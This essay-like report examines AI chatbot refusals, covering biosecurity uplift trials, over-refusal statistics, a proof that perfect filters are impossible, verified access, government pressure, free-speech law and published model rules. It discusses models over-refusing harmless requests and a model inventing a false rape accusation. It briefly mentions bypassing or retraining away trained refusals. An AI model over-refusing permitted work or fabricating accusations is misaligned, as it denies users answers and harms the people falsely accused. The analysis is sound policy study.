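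Outsiders can help estimate H. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance before the results were known. Checking these predictions against the results is a good way to find out whose estimates deserve trust.

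The choice of baseline also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, then unreleased, gave novices more help than the existing model Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Beam's users scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The small sample only weakly supports that conclusion. Comparing a new model only with a rival can also mislead, because the total help models give novices can grow steadily even if every developer shows that its model adds little to the last one released.

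### What the trials found about uplift

The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifier refusals can't explain the results.

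Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. On cell culture, an easier task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of 22 monitored steps more often. But the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

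Computer-based work gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The size of the effect is less certain than it sounds, because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 did the coding tasks, usually one each.

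The two trials are consistent, because a model can supply knowledge that a novice lacks but can't do the laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If so, trials of novices could miss the people for whom H is highest, who are also the hardest to distinguish from honest scientists.

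Amazon tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 participants write attack plans on paper, some with the model and some with a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans they revised with it.

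Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and a repeat test no longer found material uplift. The strict standard makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss a model that helps people only to start a plan or only to improve one. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are also predictions.

In the Amazon study, specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, yet the study confirmed no material chemical uplift. An answer can be expert, detailed and alarming without adding much to what a search engine provides, so a developer that refuses whatever sounds expert will refuse too much.

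These results may already understate what current models can do. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. When Anthropic explained its biology block on Fable 5 in August 2026, it said its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user significant help beyond what they could find elsewhere. The announcement gives no trial figures, so outsiders can't easily check the claim against the earlier results. Still, a year of progress is a good reason not to assume that the 5.2% success rate applies to current models.

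### What blocking costs honest users

The 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks suggests that much of the early over-refusal was avoidable. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's coding tool could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards than on Fable 5.

The company measured both figures itself, and both are relative reductions. If the old classifier blocked 200 of every 1,000 harmless questions, an 85% cut leaves 30, but if it blocked 20, the cut leaves three. Some of the cybersecurity reduction also came from the safeguards forbidding less, because a new rule lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

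Another drawback doesn't appear in these figures. Fable 5.1 still passes questions about professional drug development and laboratory research to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic's rules require this, so it isn't over-refusal, but the people affected may have the most to gain from an answer. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Switching to another model limits the user's loss to the difference between the two models' answers.

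A filter that blocks mostly innocent people isn't necessarily too strict, because that depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million people ask about a subject and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier blocks 95 of the 100 and 1% of the honest askers, which is 9,999 people, so only about one in 106 of the people it blocks is malicious. Let H be the harm prevented by blocking one malicious asker, measured in units of the harm done by wrongly blocking one honest asker. If H is 10,000, the classifier prevents 950,000 units of harm and causes 9,999, which is clearly worthwhile. If H is 100, it prevents 9,500 units and still causes 9,999, so the developer would do slightly better to let everyone through.

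### Safe completions compared with plain refusals

Besides answering in full or refusing, the developer can have the model answer in part. Suppose this safe completion gives an honest asker 0.8 of the full benefit and reduces H from 10,000 to 100. It is better than refusing as long as fewer than 1 in 126 askers are malicious, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 100) = 1 / 126. Compared with a full answer, it gives up 0.2 of the benefit to avoid 9,900 of harm, so it is better once more than about 1 in 49,500 askers are malicious. Between those two proportions, the safe completion is the best of the three options.

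OpenAI's rules for illicit behaviour now follow similar reasoning. They used to depend on whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing. According to Yuan and colleagues, they now depend on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, which is close to asking about uplift. A question about how car thieves work gets a broad overview of common methods. But if a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Mill similarly thought that others may stop a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime".

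To compare the two methods, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. It tested them on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusing model on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. It was also more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as the refusing model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The released models differed more. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on requests with unclear intent and ten points on malicious ones. Graders rated the potential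 harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of its unsafe answers about biological risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Reviewers from outside the company who had not seen OpenAI's policy agreed with the automated graders. They judged the matched models almost equally safe, at 90% for safe completion and 87% for refusal. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

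The safety results are encouraging, though OpenAI ran all the tests itself. The helpfulness scores need more careful reading, because a model can gain a full point without telling the user anything more about the subject. A flat refusal scores one, and a reply that offers only safety education or general advice scores two. The largest helpfulness gain in the matched pair, more than a point, was on malicious requests, and much of it probably came from replacing refusals with such replies. For Mill's purposes, it would be better to measure how much of the permitted information each reply contains.

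### A limit on filters

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some policies no filter can block everything dangerous and nothing else, which developers hope better filters will eventually do.

They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a filter as a program that always reaches a verdict on whether to block a text. They assume that the model could produce any finite text. A policy is "decidable" if some procedure can always work out, in a finite time, whether a text breaks it. The theorem has two parts:

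1. A filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
2. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

Suppose the second part were false, and a filter blocked every forbidden text but only a finite number of permitted ones. Someone could list those permitted texts as exceptions. The filter and the list together would then classify every text correctly, so the policy would be decidable after all. The filter must therefore wrongly block infinitely many texts.

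A computer can always check whether a request contains a phrase from a banned list, but such a list is a poor guide to danger. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would ever perform a harmful action. A program could run some other calculation first and do the harm only if that calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will finish.

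The theorem is much less discouraging than it sounds. Real chatbots limit the length of their answers, and for any fixed limit a perfect filter exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to find it. Even if a filter wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted texts, users may rarely meet a mistake, since those texts could all be ones that nobody would ever request. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes. They also do not prove that "instructions that would help a person build a weapon" is an undecidable policy. Their result about harmful messages concerns an imaginary recipient who carries out every instruction perfectly, with unlimited time and memory.

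They also give a simple bound on losses from attackers that holds for decidable policies too. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, who obtain forbidden output with probability σ and then cause a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

When σ is 1, this equals p × H in the threshold formula. Attackers look for a filter's mistakes, so its average accuracy is not enough, and refusing prevents only part of H. If half of malicious askers get the answer anyway, a refusal prevents 5,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, and the developer should answer when fewer than about 1 in 5,000 askers are malicious.

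Amer and colleagues also warn that a filter might block the argument or discovery that would show what is wrong with the policy, though they are careful not to present this warning as part of the proof. People therefore can't take a lack of criticism from the system as a sign that the policy is sound. The blocked material might also be a remedy, or an unfamiliar way of spotting a security flaw, so blocking more is not automatically safer.

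This is close to Mill's point that a belief deserves trust only if people are free to attack it. It is a reason to keep even a strict rule open to debate, and to let an outsider examine what the filter blocks. Amer and colleagues note that such a review need not make the dangerous material public.

### Mill's poison register and verified access

If a developer can't perfect its filter, it can try to find out more about who is asking. Mill suggested something similar for poisons. The seller might have to ask what the poison was for and record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what they bought. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would delay an honest buyer by only a few minutes but make a poisoner easier to trace. Mill borrowed the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence".

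AI companies have begun doing something comparable for biology and computer security. Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Security professionals and life scientists get access to Mythos 5.1 through separate verification programmes, which loosen safeguards only in their own field. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* describes a programme called Daybreak, which requires members to provide additional identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse, and it keeps its other cybersecurity safeguards in place.

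Verification lowers p in the formula, so information that is too dangerous for a public chatbot to give out can still be worth giving to a laboratory. Suppose H is 10,000 for a certain question. If 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask it are malicious, the developer should refuse to answer them. If only 1 in 100,000 verified researchers who ask it are malicious, the developer should answer the researchers.

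Verified access only partly resembles Mill's register. Mill's seller writes down the buyer's answer and then sells the poison, whereas an AI company reads the application and decides whether to accept it. That is closer to the doctor's certificate, which Mill rejected as too great an obstacle for honest buyers. Verified access can be a similar obstacle for a student, an amateur or an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them.

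The companies can reply that a register deters only people who fear being caught, and helps identify the others only after they have done harm. This may be acceptable for arsenic, where one bottle can kill a few people, but it is much less acceptable for a pathogen that could spread around the world before anyone looked up the buyer's name. Vetting people in advance is therefore easier to justify for the most dangerous biology than Mill's objection to certificates suggests. A record of who asked and why might be enough for less dangerous subjects.

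People may not ask a question if they know that someone is recording it. Mill proposed registering purchases of poison, but not of books about poison. A developer that follows him should require identification from people who ask for the technique, but let anyone ask about the history, policy and criticism anonymously.

How quickly honest people can get verified also matters. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi would have had to ask an Opus model the same laboratory question, even if she had good reasons for asking.

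## Does it matter whether a government or a company is behind the refusal?

A refusal can come from a law, from officials who press a company informally, or from the company alone. The person asking loses the same answer each time, but the source affects whether anyone else is free to supply it and whom the person can hold responsible. Officials may influence even a company's own rule. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos 5.1, but it was also working with the US government on widening access.

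### Refusals that a law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing anything that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures also forbid obscenity and the promotion of terrorism. A provider that finds forbidden content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities.

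In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published technical requirements for the security assessment that many services have to pass. Companies had to write at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which included questions about China's political system and history. It therefore had to answer many political questions acceptably instead of refusing them all, which may help explain why DeepSeek's models gave such favourable opinions of Chinese leaders. Index on Censorship notes that Chinese officials have also tested models themselves to weed out criticism of the government.

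China's rule against harming the country's image covers true criticism as well as false, so refusals under it are plainly meant to influence what people think. The rule also binds every lawful competitor, and the Great Firewall blocks many foreign services, so a Chinese user who switches chatbots will usually get the same refusal. No American company can by itself make its competitors refuse too.

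A law can also produce refusals without mentioning opinions. Several families have sued AI companies over suicides or violence that they blame on chatbots. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* warns that if such suits succeed, developers will remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and adults will lose answers they could have handled. That could happen, but a suit over help with planning an attack concerns a concrete harm. The risk depends largely on whether courts hold companies liable for specific dangerous help or for discussing distressing subjects in general.

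### Informal pressure and the Gemma case

At a US Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google executive Markham Erickson why the company's Gemma model had invented a story about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Erickson replied that language models are well known to "hallucinate", or make things up. According to The Dallas Express, Blackburn ended the exchange by telling him, "Well, then you need to shut it down."

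Blackburn then wrote to Google's chief executive about a falsehood about her. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* describes how Gemma reportedly said yes when asked whether anyone had ever accused her of rape, and listed news articles that did not exist. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, the website where ordinary users could try it. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, though it was built for developers, who could still use it through Google's programming interface. Blackburn wrote on X that Google had acted "after I demanded the company take it down", WTMA reported.

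Mchangama treats the case as an example of government censorship of chatbots. Given the timing, Blackburn's complaint probably prompted the removal, but Google's stated reason could also be true, since Google may have learned from the complaint how people were using the model. The answers she objected to had no value to anyone, and a false accusation of rape is a concrete harm. But Google withdrew all of Gemma's answers from those users, not just the false ones, and no court or agency had first considered whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

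Starbuck took the same kind of complaint to court. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss his defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A lawsuit is slower than a senator's demand, but Google can contest the facts and appeal, and the court has to consider the particular statements. If an answer has injured someone, a lawsuit is a much better way to deal with the injury.

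In an earlier case, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI over an opinion. ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and in July 2025 Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong and a misrepresentation to consumers. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* points out that Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. He never sued OpenAI, but a company may stop its chatbot from ranking presidents just to avoid a legal dispute. Users who then ask for a ranking will see only the company's refusal.

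Not all official criticism is pressure of this sort. Before an election, the Dutch data protection authority warned that several chatbots gave biased voting advice. Mchangama objects to this too, but the warning gave voters useful information about their sources and left them free to ignore it. Mill would have called that persuasion. Official criticism becomes coercion when it comes with a threat, although criticism from a regulator that can fine a company may be coercive even if the threat is unstated.

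### Making officials disclose their contacts

Informal pressure is hard to challenge because private messages between officials and companies are difficult to uncover and courts dismiss cases once the officials leave office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026 to address this ("jawboning" is the American term for such pressure). According to AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*, the bill covers coercion of AI providers as well as social media companies and broadcasters. It applies whether an official wants to add, alter or remove something, and it covers failed attempts.

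Victims could sue for compensation but not for punitive damages. The government would also have to report its communications about platforms' content decisions on a public portal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). FIRE has proposed a narrower law, the SMART Act, which would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about content moderation.

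Disclosure would have added little in the Gemma case, where the senator made her demand in a televised hearing and then took credit for the result. It would help more with private emails and meetings. It would also let people distinguish an official who reports a dangerous security flaw from one who complains about a joke, whereas a ban on all contact would treat them the same. But neither proposal can reveal a company's guess about what officials want. If OpenAI's staff had read about Bailey's letter and quietly made their chatbot more cautious, there would have been no communication to publish. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that companies should say when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced their models. That could cover some of these silent adjustments, if companies were honest.

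### The American order on "woke AI"

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and it must be neutral, without manipulating its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market (Federal Register, 2025). It objects to one model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. If that happened as described, it is a good example of an uneven refusal.

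Buyers can normally specify what they want, and a department that needs a tool for summarising documents has good reason to ask for an accurate one. But someone has to decide which answers are ideological, and a government has already begun to do so when its order gives one side's ideas as the example of dogma. Mill's objection to people who declare an opinion harmful applies here too, because people often disagree about whether a statement about race or sex is dogma or fact.

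The order makes a sensible exception that lets developers build in ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The memo that carries out the order, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lets agencies ask companies which types of output their filters restrict and what they have changed to satisfy foreign governments. Honest answers could explain some of the Oversight Board's results on criticism of foreign rulers, but the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them.

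Agencies then had to write these principles into contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires default answers that neither promote nor disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user requests a perspective. Contractors test for bias with pairs of prompts, and the department can withhold payment if they don't correct the bias.

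The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, at first went further. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce output because of a company's discretionary policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the draft to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

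Courts have disagreed about that response. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a federal court in California held in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The following month, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy elsewhere, so labelling the supplier a security risk looks more like a penalty for refusing. However, the appeals court's majority accepted that a company's influence over its own models could be a real risk.

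GSA dropped the rule against refusals in June after contractors objected. But its revised proposal would have tightened the duty of neutrality by requiring companies to "ensure" it instead of making commercial efforts, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it omits the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles." Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at its discretion.

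The order has become much milder in GSA's contracts, but it leaves officials a lot of discretion. None of these clauses governs the public versions of chatbots. They could still affect those versions, because a company may prefer to train one model that satisfies its largest customer rather than maintain two.

### The case for the company's freedom

If no government official is involved, the company can argue that declining to say something is part of its own freedom. A newspaper doesn't have to print every letter it receives, and Mill's *On Liberty* gives nobody a right to make another person write for them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases the legal version of this argument on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. He thinks the editorial control the Court recognised there extends to an AI company's choice of training data, its aims for the model's behaviour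 and its guardrails.

Users who dislike one company's choices can switch to another, which may have made different ones. This also helps discussion, since a church and a secular charity can each build a chatbot that presents its own views. A single official standard for answers would remove that variety.

Forcing companies to answer would also give officials a new power over content. Suppose a law meant to stop companies from silencing opinions required every large chatbot to answer any lawful political question. A regulator would have to decide whether a summary of both sides counts as an answer, whether two sentences are enough, and whether a warning at the top is commentary or evasion. These are judgments about what a chatbot should say. A regulator could easily make them in favour of the party in power, and the government could end up dictating the answers.

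This is a strong case against compelling answers, but it doesn't show that the refusals are harmless. A newspaper owner may have the right to keep a scandal out of the paper, but readers may still be worse off and entitled to say so. A company could also be free to refuse but required to tell people what it refuses, which would interfere with its speech much less than forcing it to answer.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

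US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech that the First Amendment protects. The main case so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 the judge was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the company could still rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*), so no higher court reviewed the question.

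Garcia's lawyers argued that output isn't speech unless a human meant to communicate something by it. They cited an old case, recounted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, in which the judges held that Blackie, a cat said to talk, was not a "person" and had no right to free speech. The obvious reply is that the chatbot doesn't need rights of its own. The digital rights group EFF argues that output can reflect the expressive choices of the model's makers and of the user who wrote the prompt, and that the user has a right to receive it.

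That reply is better for some outputs than for others. A developer doesn't choose most of a chatbot's sentences, and in *Moody* Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether content that such algorithms produce reflects anyone's editorial judgment. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that her question has led courts to focus on the speaker when they should start with the listener. A refusal may be easier to defend as editorial judgment than an ordinary answer, because people at the company often wrote the policy behind it. But a company that makes this defense would find it hard to also describe its refusals as accidents of training.

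Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a social media platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The article criticizes this distinction. If another court applied it to chatbots, companies could be liable for their models' answers but free to decline almost any request, which would give them a strong reason to refuse more.

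Leaving output unprotected could be worse. FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government would then have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a law allowing chatbots to recognise only two genders. Protecting output need not make companies immune from every claim, since people can already sue over defamation, which is speech. A court will have to consider a harder claim from a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

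The Llano County ruling suggests that even the fullest court protection for chatbot output would not help a user whom a company refuses. Such protection would stop a state legislature from censoring the output, but the company could still refuse to answer.

### Where else can users go?

Mill feared social pressure at least as much as the law, so he would not have limited his argument to governments. The argument that users can leave a company's model works only if they can do so in practice. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use Google's Gemini app each month. Many people use both, so the figures can't be added together, but they still mean that a few companies' rules affect more readers than any newspaper ever had.

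The number of products can also make the choice look wider than it is. Suzor notes that businesses and governments build services on a few foundation models. If a refusal comes from the model's training, it carries over into those services unless someone retrains the model or finds instructions that bypass it. A homework helper, a legal assistant and an office chatbot may all decline the same question because one company trained the model they share. A refusal that comes from a classifier in one company's app does not necessarily affect other services. The Oversight Board tested models directly, without the apps, so the refusals it found can carry over into services built on those models.

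A search engine is the easiest alternative for finding facts, and people in the British trials learned about as much from searching as from a chatbot. It is less useful to someone who wants help with a protest flyer or a reply to their own half-formed objection. Search engines also increasingly put an AI summary above the links, and the company behind the summary may be the one whose chatbot refused.

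Rival models are the better alternative for such requests. They currently disagree a good deal, as the critical flyers showed, and trying a second one usually takes a minute. This protection would weaken if the companies became more alike. They face the same journalists, lawsuits and large customers, so they could all decide to avoid the same subject without discussing it.

Downloadable models make it harder for any company to close off a subject, because the developer can't add a filter to a copy that someone else is running. The best ones are only months behind closed models, so they can still write a good case against a government. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American downloadable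 model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Few people own a computer that can run a model of that size, so most would have to use a copy hosted by another company, which can add its own rules. A downloaded model also keeps the refusals from its training. Kimi's developer works under China's rules, so someone who wants an essay on Taiwan's independence might do better with Ergo despite its lower scores. People with the right skills can retrain a downloaded model to refuse less. That is a safeguard for researchers and newspapers, but it doesn't help a pensioner who only has a phone.

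### When does a company's power resemble a censor's?

A company's size is an unreliable measure of its power over people's access to an argument. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot has 60% of all users and declines to argue for some opinion, but 95% of those users could easily get the argument elsewhere. The refusal shuts out 3% of the public. A second chatbot has only 10% of users, but they all work for employers or attend schools that allow nothing else, so its refusal shuts out 10%. Even if no company is dominant, the public loses the argument altogether when five companies with 20% each decline the same opinion and people have no practical alternative.

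A company's refusals resemble a censor's when they meet the condition on reason and most of the people refused have no comparable source they know about and can afford. This test has to be applied to a particular subject and group of people. A company may have no censor's power over what Londoners read about taxes, but a great deal over what its users read in a language that only its model handles well. When a model leaves something out without saying so, even users who have a good alternative can miss it.

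By this standard, no single company now comes close to a state censor's power over political opinion in countries with open markets, because many rivals will answer and downloadable models are not far behind the leading ones. That could change within a few years if the main models became more alike, or if phones and offices came with one assistant that people could not replace. It could change faster if governments banned downloadable models, perhaps for good reasons to do with weapons, because the remaining companies would then decide which political questions to answer for far more people who had no alternative.

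Unlike a government, a company in that position could not imprison a user for asking or stop a new competitor from opening. But if a competitor would need billions of dollars and several years to open, the freedom to start one does little to help someone who has to vote next month.

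## How can a particular refusal be judged?

Users can compare a refusal with the developer's published rules, which sometimes show that the model should have answered. But the rules may be bad, so a refusal that follows them can still be unjustified. The four-condition test for censorship doesn't depend on those rules. To apply it, users consider whether the model could have answered, why it declined, how hard the answer is to get elsewhere, and whether they can see and contest the reason.

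### What developers say about declining

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

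Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. In the earlier version, OpenAI (2025) rules out any use of its models for terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or making weapons of mass destruction. It ranks instructions at five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come rules that OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from the business using the model, then those from the user. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. A user who asks again more explicitly may therefore get past a default but not a root rule.

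Under the new Spec, models should approach contested opinions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a model shouldn't infer such a preference from what it thinks people want to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says that firm limits apply only where people need protection. By these rules, a model should normally write a flyer against a king when asked, because the user has requested a particular perspective. In March, before the rewrite, GPT-5.2 declined almost a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for critical flyers and limericks. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

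OpenAI recognises that not answering has drawbacks. In 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that people should be able to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the company as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". The 2026 version of the Model Spec also warns against paternalism. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and let them decide, much as Mill would warn the man at the risky bridge and let him cross.

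However, the 2025 version also tells a model to "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict. This is sensible when the model is about to delete someone's files, but less so when someone asks it an urgent question, because not answering can also do harm.

The Spec's promises about openness apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. For these, OpenAI says people should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour, and it promises more disclosure when it significantly adapts a model, for instance because of local laws. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. Copilot is a Microsoft product, so the promises don't cover its refusals, even when an OpenAI model would have written the answer.

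According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies on rules of action. Rules make a refusal easier to judge, since a user can point to the one the model broke, while people may struggle to agree on whether a model of good character would have written a particular flyer. But good character may help more when no rule fits the request. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

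The other companies' statements about political opinions are less detailed. The Oversight Board reports that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", that xAI aims to "maximize" user control, and that Google has announced nothing comparable for Gemini. These aims fit how Claude and Grok handled the Board's requests for opinions, but users can't tell from either aim whether the model will write a protest flyer for them.

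All of these companies, as well as Meta and DeepSeek, tell their users not to break local laws. This rule is reasonable, but it gives a model no reason to refuse to write a flyer about Thailand's king for a user in Australia.

### Notice, disclosure and appeal

The Oversight Board bases its recommendations on the UN's guiding principles for business, under which every company has a responsibility to respect human rights. It wants AI companies to tell users clearly when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should name the restriction and the country it comes from. The Board also wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, from training onwards, and to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human-rights law.

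Notices can't reveal a pattern the company doesn't know about, so the Board also recommends human-rights checks at every stage, from choosing training data to testing the finished product. These checks would look for whether a model has accidentally picked up a repressive country's speech rules. Companies would report and fix what they found. They would also describe their safety measures to the businesses and governments that build on their models, since those customers may not know a model has such gaps.

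Social media companies have already dealt with some of these problems. Following the Board's advice, Meta began telling users in 2024 why it had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal. Some companies also block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. An AI company could do the same with a classifier that applied Thai restrictions only to users in Thailand. This would still restrict Thais, but it wouldn't extend their government's rules to Australians. This is harder when the refusal comes from the model's training, because the same model serves both countries.

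El Touny makes six proposals that concentrate on the conversation itself:

- Developers should let users choose between two possible replies and use their choices to shape refusals.
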